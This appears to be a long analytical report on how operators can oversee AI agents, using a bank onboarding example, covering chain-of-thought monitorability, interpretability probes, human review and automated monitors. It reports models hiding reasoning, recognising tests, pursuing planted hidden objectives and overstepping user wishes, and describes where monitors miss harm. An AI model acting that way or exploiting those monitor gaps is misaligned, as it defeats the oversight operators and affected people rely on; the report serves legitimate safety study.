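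The second figure may be too high, because Astra might have seen some of the problems during training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate and admittedly rough analysis, puts the value between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Even 8 minutes would be more than twice AISI's figure for Sol, although the two analyses used different methods.

Most single steps in the bank's onboarding work would take a person less than half an hour. If what holds for mathematics also holds here, which is uncertain, Astra could do many of these steps without writing down its reasoning. A bank that upgraded from Sol to Astra might therefore get better decisions but a poorer record of the reasons for them.

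### Capability, training or architecture

Whether developers can reverse this trend depends on its cause. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure on the text of Astra's reasoning, and "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain the model's increased control over its chain of thought. It observes that this control increased together with the ability to work without a chain of thought. Unlike in earlier models, control also increased during reinforcement learning.

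Astra's architecture may make its reasoning harder to read because it uses a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once before it writes a token. A 100-layer model that ran all its layers twice could take 200 steps before writing anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent. They expect other companies to adopt the technique and extend it until people can't read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

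*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that the decline is too large for greater capability alone to explain. Nobody seems to have predicted a drop of this size, and OpenAI's own research in March 2026 found that reinforcement learning *reduces* control over the chain of thought. The commentary suggests that training data may now contain many accounts of companies monitoring their models' reasoning. It also describes the decline as concentrated in tests where a model would have something to hide. None of this rules out OpenAI's explanation, and the commentary itself attributes much of the decline to capability.

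If looping or training data is the cause, developers could restore readable reasoning by building models differently, though the models might perform worse. If capability is the cause, the loss will probably continue as models improve, and better monitoring software won't recover reasoning that a model never writes. To tell these explanations apart, a developer would have to train otherwise similar models with and without each suspected cause, which is expensive at Astra's size.

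OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than Sol and calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because its tests found the model less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI adds that the findings on evasion come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade.

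This defence is partly circular. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* points out that some of the evidence for Astra's good behaviour comes from reading its chain of thought, which OpenAI now considers less trustworthy. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that at the highest reasoning setting Astra wrote about being in a test in 50.6% of samples. Apollo therefore does not regard low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence either way.

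OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond an unspecified limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well. One option it is investigating is to monitor the models' internal states.

### Features and linear probes

At each layer, a transformer represents every token as a long list of numbers. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to something people can recognise, and they call such a pattern a feature. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic strengthened it, Claude kept bringing up the bridge, even in unrelated conversations.

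A model represents more concepts than it has numbers to store them in, so most features are stored as overlapping patterns across several numbers. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder can separate many of these features by looking for combinations of numbers that are active only occasionally.

A linear probe is simpler and checks for one thing the researcher chooses. Suppose the developer of the bank's model wants to know whether the model has detected that an article is about someone other than the applicant. The developer could collect the model's internal numbers from 1,000 cases where the article is about the applicant and 1,000 where it isn't. A program then finds a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high when the article is about someone else and low when it is about the applicant.

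If an internal state had only two numbers, the probe's weights might be 3 and −1. A state of (2, 1) would score 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, and a state of (0, 2) would score −2. With a dividing line at zero, the probe would classify the first as different people and the second as the same person. Real probes work the same way with thousands of numbers.

If the probe is accurate on new cases, the information must be present in the internal states, but the model may not use it. The probe might show that the internal states represented two different women, even though the model still refused the applicant. To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher can alter the pattern, run the model again and see whether the decision changes.

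A probe also depends on the examples used to train it. Anyone can make up applicants who share a name with a person in the news, but examples of a model deceiving its operator are much harder to obtain. Researchers therefore usually have to instruct or train a model to deceive, and deception that arises in another way might look different inside the model. Like any other monitor, a probe also can't distinguish between two cases that produce identical readings.

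Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose a concept in advance, but they find only some of a model's features. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the search found about 3% at most. Failing to find a feature for deception would therefore be weak evidence that the model had none.

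### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for reading concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it writes them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls it the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when someone slightly changes each input. It works as follows:

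1. Take the internal numbers at one layer and one token, and work out how a tiny change in each would affect the final layer, both at that token and at later ones.
2. Average these effects over many positions in 1,000 varied texts. The result is a matrix J for that layer.
3. To read a new internal state h, multiply it by J, which estimates its typical effect on the final layer.
4. Convert the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, using the same matrix W with which the model normally chooses its next token.

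In symbols, lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)), where norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The researcher then reads the highest-scoring words. Averaging identifies the words a state would generally make the model more likely to write, rather than its effect in one particular sentence.

When Gurnee and colleagues gave a model search results containing hidden instructions, the lens showed that the model had internally flagged the instructions as an attack. It also showed a model detecting a bug in code it was reading. The lens could be valuable to the bank, since an applicant might hide instructions in a document and the agent's chain of thought might not mention them.

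The lens may also help with the problem Apollo ran into. During some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readings, which suggests the model had recognised the test. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed those patterns, the model sometimes behaved maliciously, which it had not done before. An evaluator could use this method to check whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognising a test.

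The lens has large gaps. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, although extensions can handle some longer phrases. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. According to Anthropic, most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts, does not involve the patterns the lens detects. When researchers prevented Claude from using these patterns, it still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning.

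The bank's error probably arose in simple, automatic processing. If the model matched the two names without deliberate reasoning, the lens might show only "fraud" and "risk", which would fit a correct refusal equally well.

### Audits of models with planted faults

The best test of these tools is whether they help someone find a fault they don't already know about. In 2025, Anthropic ran such a test, reported by Marks and colleagues. One team deliberately trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Other teams then had to work out what was wrong with it.

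Several teams found the hidden objective, and Amodei says that some of them made productive use of interpretability tools. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data. The team that could only send the model requests, as a customer would, did not find it.

The experiment is too small to show how much each kind of access contributed. The successful teams could search the training data, which contained the cause of the behaviour, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone. Still, a deployer using a closed model has roughly the same access as the team that failed.

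Gurnee and colleagues later applied the Jacobian lens to a model with the same kind of fault, and the words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the readings. For a second model, which researchers had trained to write malicious code, the readings included "secretly" and "trick". These results are encouraging, but researchers had deliberately introduced both faults and knew what they were. The results therefore don't show how often the lens would miss a fault that arose by itself, or how often such words appear in models without faults.

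Training could also weaken the method. Gurnee and colleagues changed these internal patterns by training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model also behaved better in tasks where it wasn't interrupted. If a developer instead trained a model to keep suspicious words out of the readings, the model might learn to misbehave without those words appearing, as Baker and colleagues found with the chain of thought. None of the experiments described here tested this.

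### Amodei's forecast and Nanda's objection

Amodei compares the goal of interpretability to a medical scan that is highly likely to find a wide range of problems in a model. Anthropic aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei himself bets that it will become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He worries that AI may advance too fast for this to arrive in time.

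Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He rejects the argument, which he once believed, that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful systems. He sees it as one imperfect safeguard to combine with others. After publication, he corrected the post to acknowledge that Amodei had not explicitly called interpretability the only reliable path.

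The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. A tool could detect most of a model's problems and still miss deception, which may be rarer and harder to recognise than other faults. The positions differ on whether a scan that finds no problems will ever be strong evidence that a model is safe.

The results so far support Nanda's view on that point. The lens and the audit show that researchers can find some faults, which is real progress since 2025, but neither provides the error rate an operator would need to trust a clean result. Even the 30 million features came without a way to tell what was missing. Korbak and colleagues also expected reliable, practical tools for overseeing agents to require further research breakthroughs. A breakthrough could still come, and Amodei's own bet has years left.

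### What a bank can do with a rented model

Apart from the limits of each method, the bank has to be able to use it. The table includes the comparison runs described above.

| Method | What it can confirm | What it can't rule out | Can the bank use it on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | The model wrote down a faulty reason or a harmful plan | A cause that the text omits | Only as far as the developer supplies the text |
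| Comparison runs | The changed input affected the decision | Causes that the bank didn't think to vary | Yes |
| Linear probe | The internal states contain a chosen piece of information | Faults unlike the probe's examples | No, unless the developer runs it |
| Jacobian lens | The model is ready to put a concept into words | Automatic processing and many longer concepts | No, unless the developer runs it |

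Access can be a problem even for the first row. Customers may get a summary of the chain of thought instead of the text itself. During AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. Apollo, a specialist evaluator, had no access to Sol's chain of thought. The bank can't count on better access than AISI or Apollo had.

The developer can do some of this work for its customers. When OpenAI released Astra, it extended its monitoring to all external use of the model with tools. The monitor reads both the chain of thought and the actions, looking for signs that the model is acting against its instructions or beyond its authority. An agent that refuses the wrong woman is trying to do its job, so there is little reason to expect an alert.

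The bank could also choose a model with public weights and run it on its own computers. It would then have the full chain of thought and could train its own probes. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model, so the method doesn't depend on access to Claude. The bank would need staff who can interpret the readings, and it might have to accept a less capable model. It also couldn't use an open model to investigate refusals that a closed one has already made, because the two models may reach the same decision in different ways.

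## Human reviewers and automated monitors at scale

Suppose the bank keeps a full trace of every application and can read the model's reasoning. A compliance officer opens the refused woman's file, sees that the agent found a news story about fraud and rated the risk as high, and approves the refusal. The story gave an age that didn't match the woman's passport, and both documents were on the officer's screen. To notice the mistake, the officer would have had to suspect that the agent might confuse two people, and then compare the ages.

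### Silent defects in working code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often people notice mistakes of this kind. They gave 36 participants six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had an obvious defect in two others, which made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but passed the checks. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

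Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate varied widely by defect, but participants' confidence that their code met all the requirements barely changed.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members who attend a second class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
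| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps the request listed first, not the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, the participant rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

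Few of them had simply skipped the checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did something beyond the compulsory checks, but often it could not have exposed the defect. Rerunning the supplied example doesn't show that the program ignores refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund does, because the total should be zero. The 43 failures break down like this:

- In 6, the participant relied on the compulsory checks alone.
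- In 23, the extra checking was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code.
- In 5, the participant tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there.
- In 5, the participant produced evidence of the defect and did not recognise it.
- In 4, the participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

In 34 of the 43 cases, the participant never had the revealing evidence, although a single well-chosen test would have produced it. A hint about where to look might have helped, but more data on the screen would not have helped much.

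People did improve after seeing their results from the first three tasks. They fixed 51% of silent defects in the next three, up from 28%. They checked about as often as before, but chose better tests and interpreted them better. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is based on six people, so it is only suggestive.

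A tool that warns when a reviewer has stopped paying attention might be hard to build from eye movements or heart measurements. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded both, and neither reliably distinguished the tasks in which people fixed the defect from those in which they didn't. Time was a better indicator, as people spent 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed a defect and 5.8 when they didn't.

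The 39% is not an estimate for the bank's officers, because the researchers planted the defects, the tasks were short, and some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. The average also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the results ranged from 8% to 75%.

### How developers review an agent's work

Professional developers rely on some of the habits that failed in this experiment. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 people who regularly used coding agents at work. The interviewees rarely watched an agent while it was running and did most of their checking afterwards. To shorten that checking, they read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed, and tended to trust the agent when it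 used a library or language they didn't know. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, had shipped a feature written in it after reviewing every line and deciding that "they looked legit".

When a developer asks an agent to fix one problem, the agent may also change other parts of the code, so the developer has to review everything again.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair, because developers would save no time by using an agent if they had to reconstruct all its work. But tests can't catch silent defects, which by definition pass them. The interviews date from July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which are easier to review than the long ones that agents now take on.

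Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect the problem to get worse with use. They draw on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to step in when it fails. If the bank's officers stop verifying clients themselves, in a few years they may be worse at spotting a bad verification.

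The experiment partly supports this worry. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, so losing skill would probably matter. But people who often used agents did no worse than people who seldom did. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation. The worry is reasonable, but nobody has yet measured loss of skill well for agents.

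### Approving commands one at a time

Some operators ask a person to approve each action before the agent takes it. Claude Code used to do this by default for commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence that they review carelessly, because most commands are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too. A better test is to plant a dangerous command. Hyrax, a technology blog, reports that Anthropic did this with 1,053 testers, and 143 of them (13.6%) blocked the command. An automated monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5%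 after 50 or more requests, while the monitor's rate stayed level.

Anthropic sells the automated alternative, and testers may have had less at stake than people working on their own files, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the *plans* Claude Code proposes, so they can evidently be critical when they face one substantial decision instead of many trivial ones.

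### Pointing reviewers to the decisions that matter

If people review a few large decisions better than many small ones, a monitor could pick out the few. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to test whether language models can do this for programming agents. It has three parts with 100 examples each:

- In the first, the researchers deleted several requirements from a task document, and the monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the document no longer covers.
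- In the second, they made five changes to a program that contradict its documentation but pass its tests, and the monitor has to find them.
- In the third, they used real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor reads the session up to that objection and has to name the decision the user should have checked.

Eight models took the tests. In the real sessions, they pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases when they read the raw record. They did worse on long records. For three of the models, the average fell from 67% on the shortest third of the sessions to 42% on the longest third.

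Sun and colleagues then tried giving the monitor an organised version of the record instead of the raw one. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, groups each of the user's demands with the actions the agent took and the replies it gave, and links every item to the original text. The share of sessions in which monitors found the evidence rose to between 37% and 61%, and the average on the longest sessions rose by about 11 percentage points. This is a real gain from a program that takes little computing power, but the best monitor still missed the evidence in about four sessions out of ten.

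All of those sessions contained something worth raising, so the test could not measure false alarms. A separate test mixed 50 such cases with 50 that needed no attention. On the real sessions, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the cases that needed attention, but it also flagged 84% of those that didn't, even with the organised record. GLM-5.3 wrongly flagged only 16% of the cases that needed no attention, but it caught 54% of those that did.

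If a monitor had GLM-5.3's rates on the bank's 3,000 applications a day, it would wrongly flag about 480. At 20 minutes per trace, reading those would take 160 hours a day, the work of 20 people. That is far fewer than the 125 people the bank would need to read everything, but the monitor would miss nearly half of the cases that mattered. GLM-5.3's rates come from programming sessions, though, and a monitor tuned for one bank's work might do considerably better.

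### The arithmetic of alarms

When harmful actions are rare, most of the flags that reviewers check are false alarms, even if the monitor is very accurate. Suppose an operator's agents perform 10 million actions a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags 99% of harmful actions and 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it would flag about 99 harmful actions and 10,000 harmless ones.

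- Harmful actions: 10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100
- True alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

About one alarm in 100 is genuine. At five minutes each, reviewing the 10,099 daily alarms takes roughly 840 hours, which is full-time work for 105 people. Only the false-alarm rate changes in the next table.

| Harmless actions flagged | False alarms a day | Hours of review a day | Reviewers needed | Genuine alarms |
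|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 40,000 | 3,340 | 418 | 1 in 405 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 840 | 105 | 1 in 102 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 92 | 12 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 17 | 2 | 1 in 2 |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% reduces review time from 840 hours to 92. Another tenfold cut saves much less, because by then nearly half the alarms are real. Catching the last 1% of harmful actions would add only one alarm a day. An operator short of staff should therefore care most about reducing false alarms, provided that doing so doesn't make the monitor miss too many harmful actions.

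Reviews may take longer than five minutes. In the programming experiment, people took 10.8 minutes when they fixed a defect. At that rate, the 840 hours would become about 1,800. But the 10.8 minutes include time spent producing the code, so they probably overstate how long a review alone would take.

The operator also prevents a smaller share of harm than the 99% the monitor flags, because a reviewer has to recognise each genuine alarm. If reviewers recognised 39% of them, the operator would stop about 39 of every 100 harmful actions, and about 60 would go ahead despite having been flagged. An alarm should help by alerting reviewers to a possible problem, but after a hundred false alarms they have good reason to expect the next one to be false too. Srikumar and Nguyen describe this in cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones, and 71% of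 staff in security operations centres report burnout.

Monitoring is easier for smaller operators. With 20 actions per application, the bank's agents perform 60,000 actions a day. At the same rates, its monitor would raise 60 false alarms a day, which would take one officer five hours to review, and a genuine alarm about every two days. The same monitor can be manageable for a bank and unworkable for a company that runs agents for millions of people, as one would expect if the limit is one of scale.

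### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Those who see the gap as a tooling problem would have monitors check each other's alarms before a person sees them. The amount of computing this takes used to be an obstacle. Anthropic screens its models' text with constitutional classifiers, models that look for violations of a written policy. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computing this required from 23% to about 1%. It now runs a lightweight check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on the small share that the first check flags.

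The saving is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Say the expensive check adds 23% to the cost of running the model wherever the operator uses it, and a light check adds 0.5%. If the light check passes on 2% of the traffic, the total is:

0.5% + 0.02 × 23% ≈ 1%

If the light check passed 8.5% on to the heavier one, the total would be about 2.5%, still only a ninth of the original overhead. The light check can therefore raise quite a few false alarms, but it mustn't miss much, because the heavier check never examines what it lets through.

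Claude Code's automated monitor also works in two stages. On 10,000 real actions, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the full system only 0.4%, according to the blog gu-log (2026). But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the full system missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the first stage. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* also gives the 17% figure, along with a 5.7% miss rate on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

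This tradeoff is built into the design. The second stage receives only what the first has flagged, so it can only clear some of those flags. Most of the flags it clears are false and a few are true. A better second stage clears fewer true ones, but no later stage can recover what the first one missed.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% requires 418 reviewers, as the top row of the table above shows. Claude Code avoids this because the monitor blocks the action automatically, so people don't have to examine every case.

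False-alarm rates also depend on the material. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on the original system, reports that it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. The bank's monitor might likewise raise few false alarms about sole traders but constant ones about companies with owners in five countries. Larger classifiers generally had lower false-alarm rates, which the paper takes as a sign that the problem reflects limited capability, not a fundamental limit. This is decent evidence for the tooling view. A larger classifier costs more to run, but in a staged system it runs on only a small part of the traffic.

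### Who checks the monitor

An operator knows how many of its alarms are false because people investigate them, but it doesn't know how many harmful actions raised no alarm. In the example above, one harmful action a day is among the roughly 9,990,000 that the monitor doesn't flag. If the operator checked 1,000 of those at random every day, which would take another 83 hours, it would find a harmful one about once in 27 years.

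Suppose the monitor is much worse than its makers believe and catches only half of the harmful actions, missing 50 a day. Even if the reviewers recognised every missed case they saw, the same random checks would take 200 days on average to find the first one. Until then, the checks would give the operator no sign that the monitor was failing.

Planted tests are much quicker. If an operator plants 100 harmful actions in a safe copy of its system and the monitor flags 50, the operator learns the same day that the monitor missed half of them. Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous command worked this way. But planted tests, like the bank's invented applications, cover only problems that somebody thought of, and these may be easier to spot than real ones. The two-stage monitor missed 5.7% of artificial leaks but 17% of real oversteps. These are different kinds of misbehaviour, so the comparison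 is rough, but an operator who had tested only the artificial cases would have overestimated the monitor.

Real cases are scarce, which makes them hard to learn from. A 17% miss rate on 52 cases is nine misses, and a standard confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 30%.

A person can also review the monitor's reasons, or a second monitor can review the first, but then somebody has to test that reviewer too. In practice, each layer can be simpler than the one below it, and at some point the operator stops adding layers, relies on planted tests, and accepts the remaining uncertainty. Extra layers do little to reduce uncertainty about harms that nobody has imagined.

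### Errors that agent and monitor share

Backslash Security, a software-security vendor, accepts that Claude Code's monitor is almost certainly better than a person who clicks "approve" on nearly everything. But it questions whether one AI model should guard another, because models with similar training could make similar mistakes. If the bank's agent reads an article and mistakes two women with the same name for one person, a monitor built on the same model may well misread the article in the same way.

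How much this matters depends on how often the agent and the monitor are wrong about the same application. Suppose each misjudges 10% of applications. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on 1% of applications. If the monitor is wrong half the time when the agent is, both are wrong on 5%.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Partly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85% |
| They disagree | 18% | 10% |
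| Both wrong | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of a mistake when they agree | 1.2% | 5.6% |

When two checkers make the same mistakes, they agree more often, so the system looks more reliable even though their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave two agents the same prompt and trusted their answers more when they matched. That is sensible if the agents' mistakes are mostly unrelated, but the developer had no way of knowing whether they were.

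The bank could find out by running the agent and several candidate monitors on 1,000 old applications where it knows the right answer, then counting how often each monitor fails on the cases the agent gets wrong. It should choose a monitor by that failure rate rather than by overall accuracy. In the example, if a monitor judged 15% of applications wrongly but its mistakes were independent of the agent's, both would be wrong on only 1.5% of applications, fewer than with the more accurate monitor that shares the agent's mistakes.

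Choosing a model from another developer might reduce the overlap, though models from different companies learn from much of the same text. A different kind of check, such as comparing the ages in the article and the passport, is safer because its result doesn't depend on how plausible the story is. Shared errors are therefore partly a tooling problem with a known remedy, at least for mistakes that somebody has identified. For other mistakes, the test on old applications gives only an estimate, which covers only those the bank eventually discovered.

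### Whether review can keep up

The time reviewers spend on false alarms each day is the number of actions that day times the false-alarm rate times the review time per alarm. If the number of actions doubles every year, the false-alarm rate has to halve every year to keep that time constant. After ten years, an operator that started at 0.1% would need a rate of about one in a million.

That is conceivable, since adding one stage cut the rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But most of the improvement recorded so far is in computing overhead, which fell from 23% to 1%. That drop suggests this part of the obstacle is temporary. There is much less evidence about how fast false-alarm rates fall from year to year on the same difficult material.

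The number of genuine alarms grows too. In the example, the 99 genuine alarms take about eight hours a day. If their number doubled every year for ten years, they would take over 8,000 hours a day, even with no false alarms. That time would fall only if agents did less harm or if the response didn't involve a person.

Each alarm may also take longer to review. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, and that manual review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Fewer interruptions should reduce fatigue, but each one may involve a longer history, and the monitors in AgentMonBench did worst on long histories. Google DeepMind, which published a roadmap for monitoring its own internal agents in June 2026, expects to need "increasingly costly measures" (quoted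 in Srikumar and Nguyen).

The most effective way to save human attention is to have the monitor block whatever it flags without asking a person. The operator in the example would lose 10,000 harmless actions out of 10 million, though an agent can often do the job another way when a command is blocked. This works well when blocking does little harm and the monitor's flags are reliable enough to act on, but it works badly for the bank's refusals. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that when a monitor flags a possible violation in client onboarding, a reviewer has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as an ability to sort alarms. If the monitor blocks the letter, the woman still has no account, and somebody at the bank still has to read her file.

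## Who holds the records and who may read them

Part of the observability gap comes from limited access to evidence. The person who reads the refused woman's file sees only what the bank has. Other companies hold some of the evidence about her refusal, and only she knows that the news story is about someone else, which would settle the matter.

### The records of one news search

When the second agent searches for reports of fraud, its model, which runs on the developer's computers, writes a query. The bank's software, on servers that the bank rents from a cloud company, sends the query to a news-search company, receives an article and passes it to the model. The model then outputs "adverse coverage found". Each party would typically have a different part of the record.

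| Party | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The text the model read, its full chain of thought and its answer, for as long as the contract allows | Any way to tell whether the refusal was right |
| Cloud host | Times, machine use and network connections | Usually, permission to read the contents |
| News-search company | The query, the article and any results it left out | What the bank used the article for |
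| Bank | The application, the article and the agents' messages, if it saved them | The full chain of thought, the model's internal states and the results the search left out |
| Client | The knowledge that the article is about another woman | Everything except the letter |

The bank can find the article but may not be able to tell that it has the wrong person. The client doesn't know that the article exists, but if the letter named it, she could see the mistake immediately and correct it herself, without any monitoring tool. However, anti-money-laundering laws in many countries forbid a bank to tell clients that it has reported a suspicion about them, because a real fraudster would make use of the warning.

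Srikumar and Nguyen argue that even a bank willing to pay for logging everything an onboarding agent does can't collect the whole record, because the data is spread across companies that don't share it. Their other argument, that logging everything would be impractically expensive, is weaker, because the earlier estimate of half a cent per application makes it doubtful for this bank.

### What practitioners told NIST

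Participants in NIST's workshops described the same difficulty, which one of them called "information asymmetry in monitoring". It affects developers as well as their customers. According to a paper that Rao and colleagues cite, developers don't know how people use their models unless the companies that deploy the models monitor that use and share what they find.

Another participant complained that they couldn't see what third-party applications do with an organisation's data, or whether those applications are trustworthy. The bank has this problem with its news search. If the search company started using a language model to shorten articles, and the shortened version left out the woman's age, the bank's own trace would still look complete.

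Staff can also create gaps by using AI services through personal accounts, even when their employer provides an approved tool. Suppose a compliance officer pastes the article into a chatbot on her own phone and asks whether the refusal looks sound. The chatbot's developer may have a record of that conversation, but the bank doesn't.

These workshop comments and paper excerpts are good evidence of how access can fail, but they only weakly indicate which failures are common because they include no counts of how often each one happens. NIST staff worked from notes and chat logs rather than recordings of the workshops, and the quotations are anonymous and only nearly verbatim. In the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 participants described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors, with some choosing more than one role.

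### Incidents that companies keep to themselves

A bank that discovers its agent mixes up people who share a name could warn other banks. Suppose the warning costs it $50,000 in legal advice and bad publicity, and saves 19 other banks $10,000 each. The banks together would gain $140,000, but the first bank would lose $50,000, so it has a reason to keep quiet.

Workshop participants mentioned this lack of incentives and said that much of the relevant information is proprietary. Companies that want to report an incident may not know where to send it. One participant asked where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. The public incident databases use different criteria, and another participant thought incident monitoring depended too heavily on news coverage. An unpublicised mistake like the woman's refusal would rarely reach such a database.

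Reports can also harm the people they describe. Chan and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, warn that the times and details of an agent's activity could identify a user even if the agent's identification number does not. A report that an agent refused a bakery owner in a named small town on 3 March, after finding a story about fraud, would be enough for her neighbours to recognise her.

The law can change these incentives. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. That should help with the worst cases, but the other banks won't necessarily be warned, since the reports go to an authority and one mistaken refusal might not count as serious.

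### Clio and the loss of detail

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to learn how people use Claude without having its staff read their conversations. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions of the groups. Groups with too few people don't appear.

Tamkin and colleagues, who developed Clio, describe a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off" in a passage that Rao and colleagues quote. Suppose the bank, which handles about 90,000 applications a month, has a version of the tool that shows only groups of at least 500. If the agent confuses two people in one application out of 1,000, those 90 cases a month would disappear into a larger group, such as "refusals after adverse news coverage". If the bank lowered the threshold to 50, they might get a group of their own, but smaller groups make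 it easier to identify the people in them.

Even then, the tool would have to identify the cases as mistakes. A summary of the woman's application would probably read "agent found reports of fraud and refused", which also describes a correct refusal. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge the related weakness that Clio can't determine with certainty what a user intended by a request.

Aggregation is much better at revealing discrimination. Suppose 9,000 of the month's applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and the agent refuses 12% of them but only 6% of everyone else. Each refusal might look reasonable in its own file, but over the whole month the bank would see 1,080 refusals in the minority group, compared with 540 at the other applicants' rate. Paeth and colleagues, also cited by NIST, describe such harms as spread over thousands of people and possibly invisible in any individual case.

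To make this comparison, the bank has to know or estimate each applicant's ethnic origin, which data-protection law restricts. The European Union's AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, extends that permission to companies that only use AI systems, where the processing is strictly necessary. The amendment removes part of the limit on access but keeps the privacy rule behind it.

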